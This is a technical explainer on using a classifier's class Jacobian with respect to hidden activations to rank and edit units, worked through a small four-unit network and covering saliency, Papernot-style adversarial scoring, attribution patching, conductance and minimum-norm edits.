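# Using the Jacobian of a classifier's outputs with respect to its hidden activations to choose which units to change

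## What the matrix is and how it is computed

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, scores each class on a fixed list, and picks the class with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic, and each hidden layer produces a list of numbers that later layers use. Researchers can read these numbers while the network runs, and they can also overwrite them. Overwriting them is called an edit. An edit changes the numbers during one run but not the weights, which are the constants set during training. The class Jacobian is a table of derivatives that researchers can use to estimate, before making an edit, how it will change every class score.

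A unit is one number in a hidden layer (in a language model people also say neuron), and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. A typical layer multiplies the previous activations by weights, adds constants and passes each result through a simple function. One common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

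p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

A large language model is a classifier in the same sense. Its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and its logits score each token as a possible next output.

### Cutting the network at a layer

All the activations of a chosen hidden layer form a vector h. The network up to that layer maps the input to h, and the rest maps h to the logits, so z = g(h). *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen et al., 2018) calls this division into two functions a slice. In a language model, h is usually the layer's activation vector at one token position, and g treats the vectors at the other positions as constants.

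The class Jacobian J has one row per class and one column per unit. The entry in row i and column j is ∂z_i/∂h_j, the rate at which the logit of class i changes as unit j increases and all other units in the layer are held fixed. Each row is the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the layer's activations, and each column contains the derivatives of all the logits with respect to one unit.

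These derivatives are evaluated at one particular h, so J generally differs between inputs. If only linear operations follow h, J is the same for every input. For example, *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models at the final hidden state, where the logits are z = Wh for a fixed weight matrix W, so J = W for any text.

### A network small enough to check by hand

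Take a hidden layer with four units and the activations h = (2, 1, 0, 1). The rest of the network has one more layer, u, and three classes:

- u1 = ReLU(h1 − h3)
- u2 = ReLU(h2 + h3)
- u3 = ReLU(h4)
- u4 = ReLU(h4 − 3)
- zA = 2u1
- zB = 2u2 + u3 + 4u4
- zC = 2u3

At this h the second layer is u = (2, 1, 1, 0) and the logits are 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the network answers A. The class Jacobian is:

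| Class | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the correct answer is B, so B is the target class. Its margin is its logit minus the logit of the class that currently scores highest, so here it is 3 − 4 = −1. An edit succeeds when it makes the margin positive.

An edit d to the hidden activations changes the logits by about Jd. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, write the same first-order prediction for language models as Δz ≈ Jv, where v is the direction of the intervention. Raising h3 by 0.5 means d = (0, 0, 0.5, 0), so Jd is half of J's third column. The predicted changes are therefore −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for C, which gives logits of 3, 4 and 2. Running the network again with h3 = 0.5 gives u1 = 1.5 and u2 = 1.5, hence zA = 3, zB = 4 and zC = 2, so B wins, as predicted.

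The forecast is exact here because a ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off, and this edit switches none. The input to unit u4 is −2, so u4 outputs zero and its large weight of 4 does not appear in J. An edit that raised h4 by more than 2 would switch u4 on, and B would then gain more than J predicts.

### Backward and forward passes

The table is the product of three matrices: the weights into u, the slopes of the ReLUs (1, 1, 1 and 0 at this h) and the weights out of u. Deeper networks add more matrices to the product. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) writes the Jacobian of each layer as a diagonal matrix of slopes times the weight matrix, and each layer in turn multiplies a small change by its Jacobian. ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), which uses the same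 product for changes to a network's input, uses a sub-derivative at that point, which for ReLU means any slope between 0 and 1.

Software rarely multiplies the matrices out. It sends a single vector through the product, from one end or the other.

A backward pass from the logits yields one row of the matrix. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes setting the gradient at the logits to 1 for the wanted class and 0 for every other class, then propagating it back to the hidden layer. For class B in the small network, the weights turn this gradient into (0, 2, 1, 4) on the four u units, and multiplying by the ReLU slopes gives (0, 2, 1, 0). The 2 on u2 then goes to both h2 and h3, and the 1 on u3 goes to h4, which gives (0, 2, 2, 1) as row B.

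A forward-mode pass starts at a unit and yields one column. Put 1 on h3 and 0 on the other units. Then u1 changes at rate −1 and u2 at rate +1, which makes the logits change at rates −2, 2 and 0. (An ordinary run of the network carries values; this one carries rates of change alongside them.)

Computing the whole matrix takes one backward pass per class or one forward-mode pass per unit. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that either kind of pass typically takes two to three times as long as evaluating the function once, so the method that needs fewer passes is usually faster. The image network VGG16 has 4,096 units in its first fully connected layer and, in its usual version, 1,000 classes, so its class Jacobian at that layer takes 1,000 backward passes or 4,096 forward ones. The backward method has the greatest advantage when there is only one output.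 The survey timed a physics formula with 50 variables and one output. Computing the full gradient took about 2 times as long as evaluating the formula with the backward method and 7.7 times as long with the forward method. Changing each variable slightly and recomputing the formula took 28.6 times as long.

The backward method uses more memory than forward mode because it needs the intermediate values of the run. In the worst case, the storage grows with the number of operations. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that forward mode can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, so its memory use depends on the widest layer and not on the depth.

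Language models have more classes than hidden units. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 units at each position, a ratio of about thirty to one, so the full matrix would have around half a billion entries. Forward mode would fill it in with less computation than backward mode, but the full matrix is seldom needed. Shafran and Geva compute only its products with vectors. One forward-mode pass gives J times a direction, which is the predicted effect of an edit on every token in the vocabulary. One backward pass gives a chosen combination of rows. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also computes only products with vectors, but its matrix is the derivative of a model's final hidden state with respect to an input token's embedding. Building that matrix in full would take a backward pass for each of the model's hidden dimensions.

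For an edit towards one class, the useful quantity is the target's row minus the leader's row, which is the gradient of the margin between them. Putting +1 on B and −1 on A computes this difference, (−2, 2, 4, 1), in a single pass. The largest entry belongs to h3, since increasing h3 both raises B and lowers A. A large entry is only one possible reason to choose a unit, so the gradient alone doesn't settle which units to change.

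### Derivatives with respect to weights and inputs

It is easy to confuse the different derivatives that backward passes compute. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the same procedure can give the gradient with respect to the network's weights, its input, or the activations at some layer.

Training differentiates a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the probabilities are, with respect to the weights. The resulting change to the weights persists and affects every later input. The backward pass crosses the hidden layer to reach the earlier weights, but there it computes only a weighted sum of J's rows, from which the separate rows cannot be recovered. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the coefficients in this sum for the usual cross-entropy loss: each row's coefficient is the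 probability of its class, minus 1 if that class is the correct one.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps by computing the gradient of one class's score with respect to every input pixel, using one backward pass, and displaying its magnitude as an image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. The class Jacobian instead uses derivatives with respect to hidden activations, so it describes the effect of changes inside the network that might not result from any input image.

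Grad-CAM is closer to this report's subject because it differentiates a class logit with respect to a hidden layer. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a late layer is preferred because its feature maps, though coarser than pixels, distinguish classes better, and because raw pixel gradients tend to be noisy. Selvaraju and colleagues average the derivatives over all positions in each feature map and use the averages as weights for a heatmap that explains the classifier's answer. Choosing which units to change instead requires each unit's own derivative, including its sign.

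### Logits or probabilities

J could equally well contain the derivatives of the probabilities. The two matrices are closely related. Applying the quotient rule to softmax shows that p_c changes with its own logit at rate p_c(1 − p_c), and with the logit of another class i at rate −p_c p_i. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian of the probabilities as

∂p/∂h = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Written out for one class, the formula is easier to interpret. Let J_c be the row of class c and let m be the average of all the rows, each weighted by its class's probability. The new row is p_c(J_c − m).

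This form shows why the whole matrix shrinks when the network is confident, that is, when one probability is close to 1, even if the entries of J are large. The average m is then almost equal to the leading class's row, so the bracket is close to zero for that class. For every other class, the factor p_c is close to zero.

In the small network, the probabilities are about 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C, and the derivative of B's probability with respect to h3 is 0.70. Adding a constant 10 to A's logit leaves J unchanged, because the derivative of a constant is zero, but it reduces the derivative of B's probability to about 0.00007. Ranking units by the size of this derivative across many inputs would therefore make h3 seem unimportant on this input. The margin is now larger, but a change of 1 in h3 still moves it by 4.

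Liu and colleagues observed the same collapse in Llama-3.1-8B. They report a stability measure that, with their settings, is 1 divided by the overall size of the probability Jacobian. On one school arithmetic problem, the size was about 0.12 for a prompt that left the top two tokens 3.25 logits apart, and about 0.00002 for another prompt that widened the gap to 11.29. The model answered incorrectly with the second prompt, so someone might want to make an edit there, but the probability gradient had nearly vanished.

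Probabilities also change nonlinearly with the hidden activations, even where the logits change linearly. When h3 was raised by 0.5, the logit forecast was exact, but the forecast for B's probability was 0.59 and the true value is 0.67.

Logits also have a weakness, because adding the same amount t to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if t depends on the hidden units. Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks can therefore give the same probabilities near a given input and still have very different logit gradients. If the small network had a fifth unit that added ten times its activation to all three logits, that unit's column would hold the largest entries in J, but changing the unit could not alter the answer. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding to every logit a term that depends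 on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. This badly distorted the Grad-CAM heatmaps made from logits but did not change those made from probabilities.

Researchers differ on whether to use probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but concede that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits because they wanted images of the class itself, and optimising an image to maximise the class's probability could succeed by lowering the scores of other classes.

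That objection matters much less for edits, because lowering the leading class is a good way to change an answer. The answer depends on the differences between logits. The gradient of the margin, which is the difference between two logits, avoids both problems because a shift common to all logits cancels in the subtraction and no factor of p shrinks the result when the network is confident. The probability gradient is itself a weighted sum of these margin gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for heatmaps. Before the final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map made from probabilities is a weighted sum of the differences between the target's logit map and each rival's.

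Leino and colleagues had already differentiated the difference between two class outputs, although they took the difference after softmax. They used this to find the feature map in a middle layer of VGG16 that most favoured "sports car" over "convertible". In most of the pictures they show, that map responds to the car's hard top, which distinguishes the two classes. When they differentiated the "sports car" score alone, the top-ranked units responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has.

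## Rules for picking the units to change

A hidden layer can have thousands of units, and researchers have proposed several ways to use the class Jacobian to rank them and choose a few to edit. An influential early method came from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. Papernot and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, differentiated every class score with respect to every pixel of an image and used the resulting matrix to choose which pixels to change. The rules for hidden units start from the same kind of derivative and differ in what they multiply it by and in the inputs at which they evaluate it.

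### The Papernot score

Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer with a target class and will only brighten pixels. For each pixel i, let a_i be the derivative of the target's score, and let b_i be the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. The pixel's score is

S_i = a_i × |b_i| if a_i ≥ 0 and b_i ≤ 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise

A pixel ranks high if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the total output of the other classes. Papernot and colleagues reverse both conditions to choose pixels to darken.

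The attack repeatedly computes the Jacobian at the current image, finds the pixels with the best score and sets them to full brightness. It recomputes the Jacobian each time because the derivatives change with the image. It no longer considers pixels that have reached full brightness, and it never undoes a change. It stops when the network classifies the image as the target class or when the attack has changed a fixed maximum number of pixels.

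Papernot and colleagues chose two pixels at a time in their experiments, because few single pixels satisfy both conditions. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, so it narrowly fails the second condition. Another has −0.5 for the target and −6 for the others, so it fails the first. Their sums are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions and scores highly. Searching pairs takes longer, since 784 pixels form about 307,000 pairs. Wiyatno and Xu also found the conditions too strict for single pixels in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018). They distinguish versions of the attack by whether it brightens or darkens pixels and whether it differentiates logits or probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used logits, because softmax produced extreme derivatives.

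Their network classified handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the nine other digits and succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Darkening pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time on a smaller sample. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The network had only ten classes, and *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) describes a later attack that changes fewer pixels but takes far longer to run.

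The same score can be applied to the four hidden units of the small network, with B as the target. The derivatives of the other two classes add up to (2, 0, −2, 2). Unit 3 scores 2 × 2 = 4 and every other unit scores zero, so unit 3 ranks first under both the Papernot score and the margin gradient, (−2, 2, 4, 1). The scores for the other units differ. Raising unit 2 raises B at a rate of 2 but has no effect on A or C, so its Papernot score is 2 × 0 = 0. Unit 2 remains a candidate under the margin gradient, which subtracts instead of multiplying.

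Unit 4 shows a weakness of the margin gradient. Its entry of +1 suggests that raising h4 would help B overtake A, but C rises twice as fast as B. If h4 increases by 1.5, the logits become 4 for A, 4.5 for B and 5 for C, so C wins. The Papernot score excludes unit 4 for this reason. An editor who measures the margin only against the current leader has to check the remaining logits, or recompute the margin after each step in case the leader has changed.

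The Papernot score also gives equal weight to all the other classes, which is a problem when some of them have no probability left to lose. Combey and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a probability of 0.5 to its leading class, 0.49 to the target, 0.01 to a third class and zero to the rest. Lowering the classes at zero achieves nothing, yet their derivatives enter the sum at full weight. The revised score multiplies each other class's derivative by that class's probability, a weighting that comes from the gradient of the logarithm of the target's probability. This correction would matter even more in a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, because nearly every term in an unweighted sum would belong to a token with almost no chance of being produced.

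### What changes when the columns are hidden units

The formula and the loop work for any layer once the class Jacobian replaces the pixel derivatives. The search over pairs can be used too, although a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs.

The size of change used for pixels doesn't suit hidden units. A pixel's value lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker knows how far it can move, and Papernot and colleagues moved it all the way to the limit. A ReLU unit can't go below zero but has no upper limit, and one unit's typical activation may be many times another's, so raising both by 1 can be a small change for one and a huge change for the other.

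Another difference is that any combination of pixel values is a possible image, even if it looks odd. The earlier layers of a network may be unable to produce a given combination of hidden activations from any image at all. The reason for changing few values is also different. Papernot and colleagues wanted people not to notice the attack, and they tested this on human volunteers. Nobody looks at a hidden layer in this way, but an edit to a few units is easier to interpret and may disturb less of the network's other behaviour. (An edit can also spread small changes over every unit, which makes a ranking unnecessary.)

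### The class gradient and the margin gradient

The simplest score for a hidden unit is its entry in the class Jacobian's row for the target class t:

s_j = ∂z_t/∂h_j

In *Understanding Deep Networks with Gradients*, Lo and Ding call the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to one unit the unit's prediction gradient. They mostly use the entry for the correct class, and they also average this over all images of a class.

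Their test network recognised the faces of 15 people and had 23 feature maps in its convolutional layers. They scored each map by taking a norm of its units' gradients, then set the highest-scoring maps for each of five people to zero. With ten maps removed, the network failed almost completely, whereas removing the ten lowest-scoring maps left the error below 25%. So the norm located maps that the network depended on. It can't guide an edit by itself, however, because it discards the gradients' signs and so doesn't show whether to raise or lower a map. The scores are also hard to compare between classes, since the highest was 0.25 for one person and 0.002 for another.

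For class B in the small network the plain gradient is (0, 2, 2, 1), a tie between units 2 and 3. The margin gradient breaks the tie in favour of unit 3, which also lowers A:

s_j = ∂(z_t − z_r)/∂h_j

where r is the class that currently leads. Since the answer depends on the gap between the two logits, this is the better score for an editor.

Both scores depend on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller, but the network still computes the same function. In the small network, shrinking h2 to a tenth of its present scale would raise its margin gradient from 2 to 20 and put unit 2 far ahead of unit 3, without changing the network's outputs.

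### Gradient times a plausible change

Multiplying the gradient by the distance a unit might move removes this dependence. In a second variant of the attack, Combey and colleagues similarly multiply each pixel's derivative by how far the pixel can still move. A pixel at 0.95 can gain only 0.05, so it ranks low even if its derivative is large.

Since a hidden unit has no fixed maximum, the usual choice is its activation on some other input, the reference. If h′ is the layer's activation vector on the reference input and M is the margin, the score is

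s_j = (h′_j − h_j) × ∂M/∂h_j

This is the first-order prediction for replacing one unit's activation with its value on the reference. Making that replacement and rerunning the network is called activation patching, and the estimate is called attribution patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the estimate as a first-order Taylor expansion and show that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every unit for a pair of inputs, whereas patching requires a separate run for each unit. They count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so they use the estimate as a filter and then patch the highest-ranked components to check them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, apply the same formula to the neurons of current language models,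 using the difference between two tokens' logits as the score, and warn that the estimates can be far off.

The reference here is an input that the small network classifies as B, with h′ = (1, 2, 0, 1). Its logits are 2 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. The differences from the current activations are (−1, 1, 0, 0), and multiplying them elementwise by the margin gradient gives (2, 2, 0, 0). Units 1 and 2 now tie for first. Unit 3, which ranked first by the margin gradient alone, scores zero because its activation is the same on both inputs.

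An older version of this rule uses zero as the reference. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky removed unimportant units from small networks, measuring a unit's relevance by how much the error would grow without it. To avoid testing every unit separately, they imagined a gate that multiplies each unit's activation by 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and differentiated the error with respect to the gate. By the chain rule, this derivative is the unit's activation times the derivative of the error with respect to the activation. They found that the choice of error function matters. With squared error, the unit that handled 15 of the 16 cases in one small network scored lower than the unit that handled the one exception, because the gradient of squared error nearly vanishes on cases the network already gets right. With a linear error function, the first unit scored 1.49 and the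 second 0.17. The gradient of a probability shrinks similarly when the network is confident.

A study that covers many pairs of inputs also needs a rule for combining their scores. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel, which suits a search for components that matter to a behaviour. Averaging the signed scores is better for choosing units to change in the same way on every input, because a unit that helps on half the inputs and hurts on the other half is a poor choice.

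### The gradient averaged over a set of inputs

Leino and colleagues average the derivative over a chosen set of inputs and call the result influence. For the margin, the formula is

χ_j = average over inputs x of ∂M/∂h_j, evaluated at h(x)

The set may contain a single input, all images of one class or a whole dataset. With one input, the score is the gradient. With all images of a class, the score measures how strongly the output responds to the unit across the class, and can reveal effects that are absent at a single input. In the small network, B's derivative with respect to h4 is 1 at the current activations because unit u4 is off. On an input with h4 = 4, the derivative would be 5, and the average over the two inputs would be 3.

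They derive this formula from five axioms, three of which concern the inputs of a function:

- Linear agreement: if the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the influence of an input is its weight.
- Distributional marginality: if two models have the same derivative with respect to an input everywhere in the chosen set, the input has the same influence in both.
- Distribution linearity: the influence over a mixture of sets is the same mixture of the separate influences.

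Only the average gradient satisfies linear agreement, marginality and distribution linearity. The proof starts with a single point, where the network has the same derivative as a linear model whose weight is set to that derivative. By linear agreement, the influence in the linear model equals this weight, and by marginality, the influence in the network is the same. Any set is a mixture of single points, so by distribution linearity, the influence over the set is the average of the derivatives at those points.

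Two more axioms extend the result to hidden units. Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence not depend on how one cuts the network around it, as long as the unit computes the same value and affects the output in the same way. Preprocessing requires a hidden unit that exactly reproduces an input to have the same influence as that input.

Marginality makes a score depend only on activations that really occur, which is useful in practice because a network's behaviour outside its normal range is unpredictable. Linear agreement is more open to dispute because it sets an input's influence equal to its weight even if that input hardly ever varies. Anyone who wants the score to reflect variation would reject it. The theorem therefore shows that the average gradient is the only measure of sensitivity that meets these conditions, but not that an editor should rank units by sensitivity.

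Leino and colleagues also tested a ranking made this way in the first fully connected layer of VGG16. They kept only the units with the most positive and most negative influence on a class and set the others to zero. The reduced network often recognised the class better than the full one, with less than a quarter of the units. For chainsaws, the share of images it recognised rose from 14% to 71%. Choosing units by their average activation gave only 21%, which is evidence that a highly active unit does not necessarily matter to the answer.

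### The gradient accumulated along a path

A gradient describes one point, so it can be zero even when a larger change would have a large effect. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) illustrates this with a hidden unit y = 2x whose output is capped at 1. At x = 1 the cap makes the gradient zero, so gradient times activation is also zero. Yet the unit is responsible for the whole rise in the output from 0 to 1 as x increases from zero.

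Their remedy, called conductance, starts from a baseline input such as a black image and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Each hidden unit's activation changes along the way. At every small step, one multiplies the gradient at that point by the unit's change during the step, and then adds up the products:

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) (dh_j/dα) dα

Here F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The original definition traced each input variable's effect through the unit separately, which required a lot of computation. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) uses the chain rule to derive this simpler form, which ordinary gradient software can compute. With a single step, the sum is the gradient times the difference from the baseline, which links it to the previous rules.

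For an edit, the path can run from the current input towards a reference of the target class. Suppose h4 rises from 1 to 4 in the small network and nothing else changes. Gradient times difference gives 1 × 3 = 3. Along the path, the gradient is 1 until h4 reaches 3 and 5 after that, so the sum is 1 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 7, the exact change in the margin.

The scores of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the output between the two ends of the path, a property Dhamdhere and colleagues call completeness. It applies to changing all the units together, so a single unit's score may differ from the effect of changing that unit alone.

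Some current work on language models uses a hybrid. The method described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) averages the gradient over several points on the line between two inputs and multiplies it by the total difference in activation. This gives the same result as conductance if the hidden unit's activation changes at a steady rate along the line. However, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the activation can rise and then fall. Suppose a unit goes from 0 to 1 and back, with a gradient of 5 on the way up and 1 on the way down. Its conductance is 4, but its activation is the same at both ends, so an editor has nothing to change.

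Conductance and influence can also have opposite signs. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes −x and passes the result straight to the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, so the unit's conductance is −1, but its influence is +1. They regard the positive influence as a mistake. Leino and colleagues reply that conductance divides up a change that took place, while influence measures how the output responds to the unit, and they see no reason why a measure of response should satisfy completeness. For choosing which units to change, +1 is the useful number here, because raising the unit raises the output.

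### When sensitivity and natural variation disagree

The table gives the scores for making the small network answer B. The reference is again the class-B input at (1, 2, 0, 1). A positive number in the last two rows means the replacement helps B.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot score, raising units | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient of B's logit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Margin gradient | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
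| Margin gradient averaged over the current input and the reference | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Margin gradient × change to zero | 4 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Margin gradient × change to the reference, in one step or along a straight path | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging doesn't alter the margin gradient here because the same ReLUs are on for both inputs. Changing unit 3 would strongly affect the output on either input, even though unit 3 is zero on both.

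All the leading choices would make the network answer B. Lowering h1 or raising h2 to its reference value gives B a lead of 1, as does raising h3 to 0.5. The edits to units 1 and 2 give them values that they have on a real class-B input. But if unit 3 is zero on every input, raising it puts the layer in a state that never arose in training, so training didn't shape how the later layers respond to it. Mozer and Smolensky had already noticed a related case, in which a unit has strong outgoing connections but nearly constant activity and could be replaced with a fixed number.

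A single reference can mislead as well. Suppose that another class-B input has the activations (2, 1, 1, 1). Its difference from the current input is (0, 0, 1, 0), and gradient times difference gives (0, 0, 4, 0), which ranks unit 3 first again. If some class-B inputs activate unit 3 and others don't, a ranking based on one of them partly depends on which input the researcher picked. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for scoring a model's inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the general principle that when two methods use different references or paths, a disagreement between their scores reflects those choices and not the model. An editor can reduce the problem by using many references from the target class and reporting how much the ranking varies.

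Some evidence suggests that scores which include a unit's movement favour units that differ between classes. Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the filters of a large image network by four scores, then trained a small classifier to distinguish five kinds of image using only the top five filters from each score. Over four such tasks, accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for influence and 47% for activation. The test rewards variation between classes, so it is stronger evidence for this difference between the scores than for which units are best to edit.

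Shafran and Geva found a similar gap in four language models, using directions that combine many units. Within each layer, the output's sensitivity was concentrated in a small number of directions, with medians between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the layer's dimensions. They then looked for directions that represent 50 concepts, using texts another language model wrote for each concept. Some directions were differences between the average activations on texts that express a concept and on neutral texts. Others came from probes, small classifiers trained to detect the concept from the activations. For steps of equal length, the output was 90% more sensitive to the difference directions than to random ones, but only 38% more sensitive to the probe directions, so a direction can be good for detecting a concept and still be a weak place to intervene.

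## The smallest change that reaches a chosen class

Small changes spread over the whole layer can reach the same class as changes to a few selected units, and the class Jacobian directly gives the shortest such spread-out change.

Let g be the gradient of the margin M. To first order, an edit d changes the margin by g·d, so the target draws level when g·d = −M. Many edits satisfy this equation. Each consists of a part along g and a part at right angles to g, and the part at right angles adds length without moving the margin. Dropping it leaves the shortest edit:

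d = −M g / |g|²

Its length is |M| / |g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient.

In the small network with B as the target, g is (−2, 2, 4, 1), its squared length is 25, and M is −1. The shortest edit is therefore (−0.08, 0.08, 0.16, 0.04), with length 0.2. Rerunning the network gives 3.52 for both A and B and 2.08 for C, so a slightly longer step makes B win. Changing only unit 3 would take an edit of length 0.25. The difference grows with the size of the layer. If all 4,096 entries of a gradient had the same magnitude, changing only one unit would take an edit 64 times as long as the shortest one.

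### Several logits at once

Suppose the editor wants the classifier to choose C, whose score is 2 below A's. The smallest edit that closes this gap is (−0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.33). It makes A and C equal at 2.67, but it also raises B from 3 to 4, so the classifier chooses B.

The remedy is to ask for several changes together. Let Δ be the list of wanted changes in the logits. The shortest edit that achieves them to first order is

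d = J⁺Δ, with J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹

This formula for J⁺, the pseudo-inverse of J, holds when no row of J is a linear combination of the others. Otherwise, the pseudo-inverse still exists and gives the shortest edit among those that come closest to producing Δ.

The same formula works for margins if each row of the matrix is the gradient of one margin. For C, the two rows are the gradients of C's margins over A and B, which need to rise by 2 and 1. The solution is (−0.38, −0.31, 0.08, 0.54), with length 0.73, and it brings all three logits to 3.08. Unit 3 changed most when B was the target, but here it changes by only 0.08.

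### Recomputing the Jacobian after each step

Both formulas use derivatives at the starting point. Suppose the editor wants B to lead A by 11. The formula gives the edit (−0.96, 0.96, 1.92, 0.48), but rerunning the network with this edit gives a lead of only 9.24. Unit u1 switched off partway through the edit, so A's logit reached zero and could fall no further. With u1 off, the margin gradient is (0, 2, 2, 1), and a second step along it adds exactly the missing 1.76.

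In a language model, the derivatives change continuously because the layers contain smooth functions and products of activations. People who edit activations therefore usually take small steps and recompute J after each one, as Papernot and colleagues did with pixels.

### Different edits with the same effect

Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1, 0) to the small network's activations changes no logit near the starting point, because the next layer uses units 1, 2 and 3 only through h1 − h3 and h2 + h3. This direction leaves both unchanged and spans the null space of J.

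So an edit with a given effect is never unique here. Each of these three edits lowers A by 1, raises B by 1 and leaves C alone:

| Edit | Units changed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 0.50 |
| (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0.71 |
| (−0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0) | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.41 |

The last row is the pseudo-inverse solution. A researcher who raises unit 3 and sees B win might call unit 3 responsible for B. Another researcher could get exactly the same logits by changing only units 1 and 2, and name those units instead. Because the logits are identical, they can't be used to decide which researcher is right. The pseudo-inverse gives a single answer only because the researcher has chosen to prefer short edits.

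In a layer of n units, the edits that leave every logit unchanged to first order form a space of dimension n − rank(J), where rank(J) is the number of linearly independent rows of J. This space has 4 − 3 = 1 dimension in the small network and at least 4,096 − 1,000 = 3,096 in the first fully connected layer of VGG16. If only one margin must stay fixed, the space has n − 1 dimensions.

A language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than units per position, so J can have rank n and no exact null space. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that the freedom in choosing a change is still very large in practice. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour. The paper's proof is the null-space argument that if v is a steering vector and v₀ lies in the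 null space of J, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, so behaviour alone can't identify v.

Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits, among them formality and truthfulness. For each trait they computed v as the average difference in activation between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random vectors at right angles to v and scored the generated texts with automatic classifiers. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

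They also compared v with the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in quite different directions, yet every Cohen's d was below 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between them was −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite directions, but Cohen's d was only 0.19. Many directions may have the same effect, or the classifiers may have missed real differences.

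The logit measurements support the second reading. A vector perpendicular to v need not lie in the null space of J, and these vectors evidently didn't. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as v, the logits moved 54% to 105% as far as v had moved them, whereas a null-space vector would hardly have moved them. They point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further still, so that the addition moved them only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But the replacement shifts the activations about 1.41 times as far as the addition does, so we would expect a ratio near 0.71 even if the later layers responded equally to every direction. All five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

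Their estimate of the null space's size has a similar weakness. They counted the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts and found between 57 and 63 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. This measures which directions the activations vary in, not which directions affect later layers, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the two coincide. They can differ, as with unit 3 of the small network, which is inactive but would affect the output if changed. The algebra is sound, and the experiments show that some texts are hard for classifiers to tell apart, but they don't show that the logits stay the same.

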